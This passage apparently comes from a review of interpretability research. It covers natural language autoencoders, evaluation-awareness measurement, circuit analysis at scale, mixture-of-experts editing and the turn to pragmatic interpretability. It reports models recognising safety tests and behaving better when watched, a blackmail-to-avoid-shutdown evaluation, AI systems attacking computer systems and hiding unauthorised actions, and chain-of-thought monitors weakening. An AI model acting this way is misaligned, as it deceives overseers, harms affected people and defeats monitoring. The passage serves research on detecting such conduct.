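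Researchers can test claims about a model's thinking indirectly when an experiment can reveal the answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 exam questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to work out the cause from an NLA description alone. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and better NLA designs didn't help.

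Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that agents with activation-reading tools predicted how a change to the prompt would affect a model's behaviour no better than agents that only read the conversation. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

NLAs did better at identifying what a model had inferred about a text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The verbalizer may have made some of these inferences itself, but the result is good evidence that NLAs can reveal information the model doesn't report. With longer training, the descriptions became less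 useful for dating books even as reconstruction continued to improve.

### Measuring unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Some models say they suspect a test, but a model could also recognise one without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this in Opus 4.6. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation, and a language model judged whether each NLA description referred to being tested. They flagged a conversation if at least one description did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

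By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in 16% of conversations in a test of destructive coding, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. The method also flagged two of 50 sampled programming sessions from inside Anthropic, both of which were about designing tests. The researchers took this 4% as a rough false alarm rate. The method flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and the model never mentioned a test on seven of those ten.

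The method flags a conversation if the judge flags any one of 50 descriptions, so it is sensitive to rare errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations ($1 - 0.999^{50}$).

Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected in three comparisons:

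- It was usually higher on tests than in real use.
- It rose in all six evaluations they tried when they added a steering vector for being tested, and fell when they subtracted it.
- It fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to be more realistic, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results suggest that the NLA detects something in the activations related to testing, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested. The first and third comparisons also change the text, so the descriptions might reflect how much a prompt resembles a benchmark. Steering doesn't rely on the prompt, but it adds the signal that the NLA is supposed to detect. The percentages don't estimate how strongly the model suspects a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare conditions.

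*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, presenting the two options in both orders, and comparing the scores for the two words. This is simpler, but the question suggests the possible answers. An NLA gets no such hint, so a mention of testing in its description is stronger evidence.

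The NLA measure can also miss awareness that the model openly expresses. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 sampled tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long, so the sample could easily miss the relevant passage. But the suspicion was missing from the NLA's descriptions even next to the words in which the model stated it.

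## How far do these methods work on the largest models?

A method can scale in some ways but not others. The most obvious measure of scale is the number of parameters, or weights. Meng and colleagues, for example, found similar causal tracing patterns in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters. The number of edits or features can grow separately. UltraEdit made two million edits, but only to models with six to eight billion parameters. The behaviour under study can also be longer or more complex. Most circuit studies explain a single token at the end of a short prompt, whereas an agent may write thousands of tokens before the action to be explained. Finally, someone has to interpret the results. Lindsey and colleagues used an algorithm to draw their attribution graphs, but still had to group the features by hand.

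### Circuit analysis in Chinchilla

In July 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, an early test on a large model. They studied Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Chinchilla answers the exam questions in MMLU by giving the letter of an option. The researchers studied how the model gets from the text of the right option to its letter, but didn't try to explain how it determines which option is right.

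The standard techniques worked on Chinchilla much as they do on GPT-2. The researchers measured how much each component adds directly to each letter's score, looked at where the heads attend, and used activation patching. This narrowed more than 5,000 heads and 80 MLP layers to a small set that writes the answer to the output. Some of these are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the right option and raise that letter's score.

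Explaining how these heads find the right label was harder. Each head uses vectors to match one position with another, and on ordinary questions the researchers could compress these vectors into far fewer dimensions without losing performance. The compressed vectors seemed to encode, at least partly, an item's place in a list. A head could then use "second item" to locate B. But this explained only part of what the heads did when the options were labeled with random letters.

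The techniques ran on a model more than 40 times the size of GPT-2 XL, so the number of parameters was not the main obstacle. However, people interpreted the results, and the explanation was incomplete even though the behaviour was simple.

### Above 100 billion parameters

The largest open-weight models are now far bigger than Chinchilla, and there is little published evidence on how they work internally. Nick Cammarata makes the strongest claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons in modern language models are understandable without a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata started OpenAI's project to label neurons and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, roughly 90% had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were still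 unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. The OpenAI project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools, newer architectures, and a misreading of neurons that respond to several things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it mixes unrelated concepts, even though each one developed from the last. If most mixtures arise this way, superposition is a much smaller problem than researchers working on sparse autoencoders assume.

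The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the count includes. Understanding individual neurons also falls far short of explaining a model's behaviour. Earlier tests found that even confident neuron labels gave little information about a neuron's effect on the output.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested the effects of neurons in open-weight models. They used a neuron's activation for detection and the vector it adds to the residual stream for steering. They chose neurons by their descriptions, their strongest activations and their contribution to the output, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with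 neurons worked about as well as trained methods. These results are good evidence that some neurons have predictable effects, but not that a list of neurons would explain how a model reaches a decision.

Researchers studying the leading closed models have mostly examined representations rather than whole circuits. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic researchers described representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that causally influence its outputs, according to the listing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers. The table gives the largest, or probably largest, model for each method in the studies discussed so far. Developers don't publish the sizes of most closed models.

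| Method | Model | Parameters | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 2022 | Meng and colleagues |
| Activation patching, with manual analysis | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 2023 | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Circuit search with ACDC | Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2026 | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
| Attribution patching | Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 2026 | Zhang and Wang |
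| Editing with ROME or MEMIT | GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 2022 | Meng and colleagues |
| Editing by fine-tuning | Several models | Up to 72 billion | 2025 | *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* |
| Contrast-consistent search | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 2023 | Farquhar and colleagues |
| Linear probes for lies | Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2026 | Al Zami and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoders | GPT-4 | Unpublished | 2024 | Gao and colleagues |
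| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Unpublished | 2025 | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Activation oracles | Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2025 | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Steering vectors | Claude Opus 4.6 | Unpublished | 2026 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Natural language autoencoders | Claude Opus 4.6 | Unpublished | 2026 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Labelling single neurons | Kimi K3 | Trillions | Undated | Cammarata |

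Methods that read or change one activation at a time have been used on production models. Automatic circuit search is furthest behind because it has to compare a huge number of connections. Gradient shortcuts avoid this but are less reliable. Methods such as MEMIT are limited more by the design of newer models than by their size.

### Why mixture-of-experts models are harder to edit

ROME and MEMIT treat the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory. Many recent models have no such single matrix because they are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Each of their MLP layers consists of many smaller MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in a layer and uses 8 for each token. This design lets a model store much more without doing more computation per token. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs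 via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen3.6 among the models that use it.

For an input $u$, the router computes a score $s_n = u \cdot e_n$ for each expert, where $e_n$ is a learned vector. It selects the set $S$ of experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to one:

$$g_n = \frac{\exp(s_n)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad v = \sum_{n \in S} g_n W_n k_n$$

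Each selected expert has its own key $k_n$ and its own matrix $W_n$, and the layer's output $v$ is their weighted sum.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, and the router selects the top two. The first expert gets a weight of 0.62 and the second 0.38. If an editor changes only the first expert, 62% of that change reaches the layer's output. If the same fact is worded differently, the router may select different experts, and then the edit may have no effect.

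An edit can also change the routing in later layers. Suppose the four scores belong to a later layer, and an edit in an earlier layer shifts its input slightly, raising the third score from 1.4 to 1.6. The third expert now replaces the second, so what the second expert stored for this token no longer reaches the output. A small shift in the input usually causes a small shift in the output of an ordinary transformer, but with routing it can switch the token to a different expert's weights.

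Editing every expert at once avoids having to choose among them, but the usual formula would then require inverting a very large matrix. With 128 experts and keys of length 1,000, the matrix would have 128,000 rows and 128,000 columns, or more than 16 billion entries.

### Two editors for mixtures of experts

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, extend AlphaEdit to this setting by giving each expert its own projection $P_n$, which they compute from that expert's keys on prompts whose answers should stay the same. Each expert's weight change has the form $\hat{\Delta}_n P_n$, and the editor looks for the changes that minimise

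$$\sum_i \Big\| \sum_n g_{i,n}\,(W_n + \hat{\Delta}_n P_n)\, k_{i,n} - v_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_n \|\hat{\Delta}_n\|^2$$

Here $i$ runs over the new facts and $v_i$ is the output that produces the new answer. If the projections work perfectly, the layer's output doesn't change on the protected prompts, so later routers receive the same inputs and choose the same experts.

The algorithm avoids the enormous matrix by solving for one expert at a time while holding the others fixed. It updates only the experts most relevant to an edit. On CounterFact and ZsRE, Gu and colleagues report better efficacy and generalization than editors designed for ordinary models and adapted to MoE, along with high specificity and more stable routing.

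As with AlphaEdit, some of each edit leaks through the projection. The mathematical analysis of routing also describes only gradual shifts in the weights and leaves out the step that selects the top experts. It therefore doesn't cover the sudden replacement of one expert by another, which a small leak could cause when their scores are close.

Going through the experts one by one is slow. Maksimov and colleagues instead compute the change to all of them in one step, with an algebraic rule called the Woodbury identity. For each new fact, they multiply every expert's key by its router weight and join the results into one long column. If these columns form the matrix $\Psi$, and $R$ contains the gaps between the desired and current outputs, the change is

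$$\Delta = R\,(\Psi^{\top}\Psi + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Psi^{\top}$$

The matrix to invert now has one row per fact. For 100 edits it has 100 rows and columns, however many experts there are.

Combining this formula with MEMIT's way of spreading an edit over several layers worked badly. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to the long columns, which treat the experts as one big matrix and ignore the structure the experts share. Their full method, MoTE, therefore restricts the change to a Tucker decomposition, a compressed form that describes all the experts' changes through a smaller set of shared factors. It collects activations once, at the last edited layer, and reuses the resulting solution for the earlier ones. MoTE matches strong baselines on efficacy, generalization and specificity, and is up to six times faster.

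Reusing one solution is a considerable approximation because every layer has its own router and keys. The tests for both editors also rely largely on measures that can look normal in a model that has lost its general abilities. The tests show that MoE models can be edited quickly, but long sequences of edits may cause the same problems as in ordinary models and also make routing unstable.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

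The research groups at two leading developers have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted its focus from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it did. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Steering changes the model being tested, so 8% may not be the rate in ordinary use. But the result gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the original 0%, and the researchers got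 it with a single vector, without having to explain how the model recognises tests.

Nanda and colleagues consider this typical. They think interpretability's practical successes have come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse-engineering remains far out of reach. They also think they misjudged their own progress. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured success by how well an autoencoder of a given sparsity could reconstruct activations. Those scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error needed to be. They learned much more from practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

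*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a "proxy task", a test with a measurable result that would count as evidence of progress on the real goal. It advises researchers to try prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning first, and to design new methods only if these fail. Following this advice would have exposed several of the problems with sparse autoencoders earlier.

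Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, on December 3, 2026. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models reason and generalize (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

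Models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, reading the chain of thought will catch fewer problems, and monitors will have to read activations.

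The other main reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model represented when it acted and which parts of the context led it to act. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and the team has put considerable effort into such investigations.

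These methods are probably closer to being useful for investigations than for monitoring. When Al Zami and colleagues tested lie detectors at a low false-alarm rate, the detectors missed more than half of the lies. Researchers also have to confirm the descriptions from natural language autoencoders by other means. An investigator with several weeks to study one incident can do that, but an automatic monitor that reads millions of conversations can't.

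### The case for the longer programme

DeepMind's team can't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment, and it doesn't claim that the approach is useless or should stop. Nanda is more pessimistic. According to interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

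One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objects to choosing research by its expected effect within ten years. The critic argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have dropped them if they had had to predict this first. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small practical improvements. Both can be right about the history of science, but neither argument shows how likely this programme is to succeed.

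*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the pragmatic approach may not keep the methods that produce the most understanding. Methods that read activations take a lot of resources, and the approach keeps them only if they beat methods that only read text. AxBench gives this argument some support, because prompting won at adding concepts to answers even though it reveals nothing about how the model represents them. But without such comparisons, researchers would have no easy way to notice that they were fooling themselves, as DeepMind's team thinks it did with reconstruction error.

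Cammarata offers a better argument for the longer programme, with evidence that it has become easier. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were. The improved model stayed interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes, though a neuron that covered many kinds of car in a smaller version was replaced by several more specific ones in a larger version. If language models behave the same way, researchers could study their circuits directly and use AI agents to run the experiments, which would greatly reduce human effort.

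That effort has been the hardest kind of scale to deal with, so the claim should be tested properly. Researchers could predict from neuron descriptions alone how suppressing a group of neurons in a large language model would change its answers to new prompts, then compare these with predictions from someone who sees only the prompts. The idea has already attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring Goodfire or working with it.

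### Who can study a closed model

Every method in the table needs a model's activations, and many also need its weights or gradients. Someone who uses Claude or GPT through a public service normally gets only text. The developer's staff and any outsiders it gives access to can run these methods. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the autoencoder work on GPT-4 or the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

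Outside researchers can repeat the method on other models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and natural language autoencoders for popular open models. Much of the evidence on invented details in the autoencoders' descriptions comes from these released versions. This evidence can't establish how accurate the descriptions are for Claude, because error rates differ between models and training set-ups.

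Very large models are hard to study even when their weights are open. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes of memory for its weights alone, so few university groups can run one, let alone patch it thousands of times. With a closed model, outsiders can still test claims about visible behaviour, such as that a certain kind of prompt triggers replies in Russian, but no prompt would let them check a developer's report that its model recognises a test without saying so.
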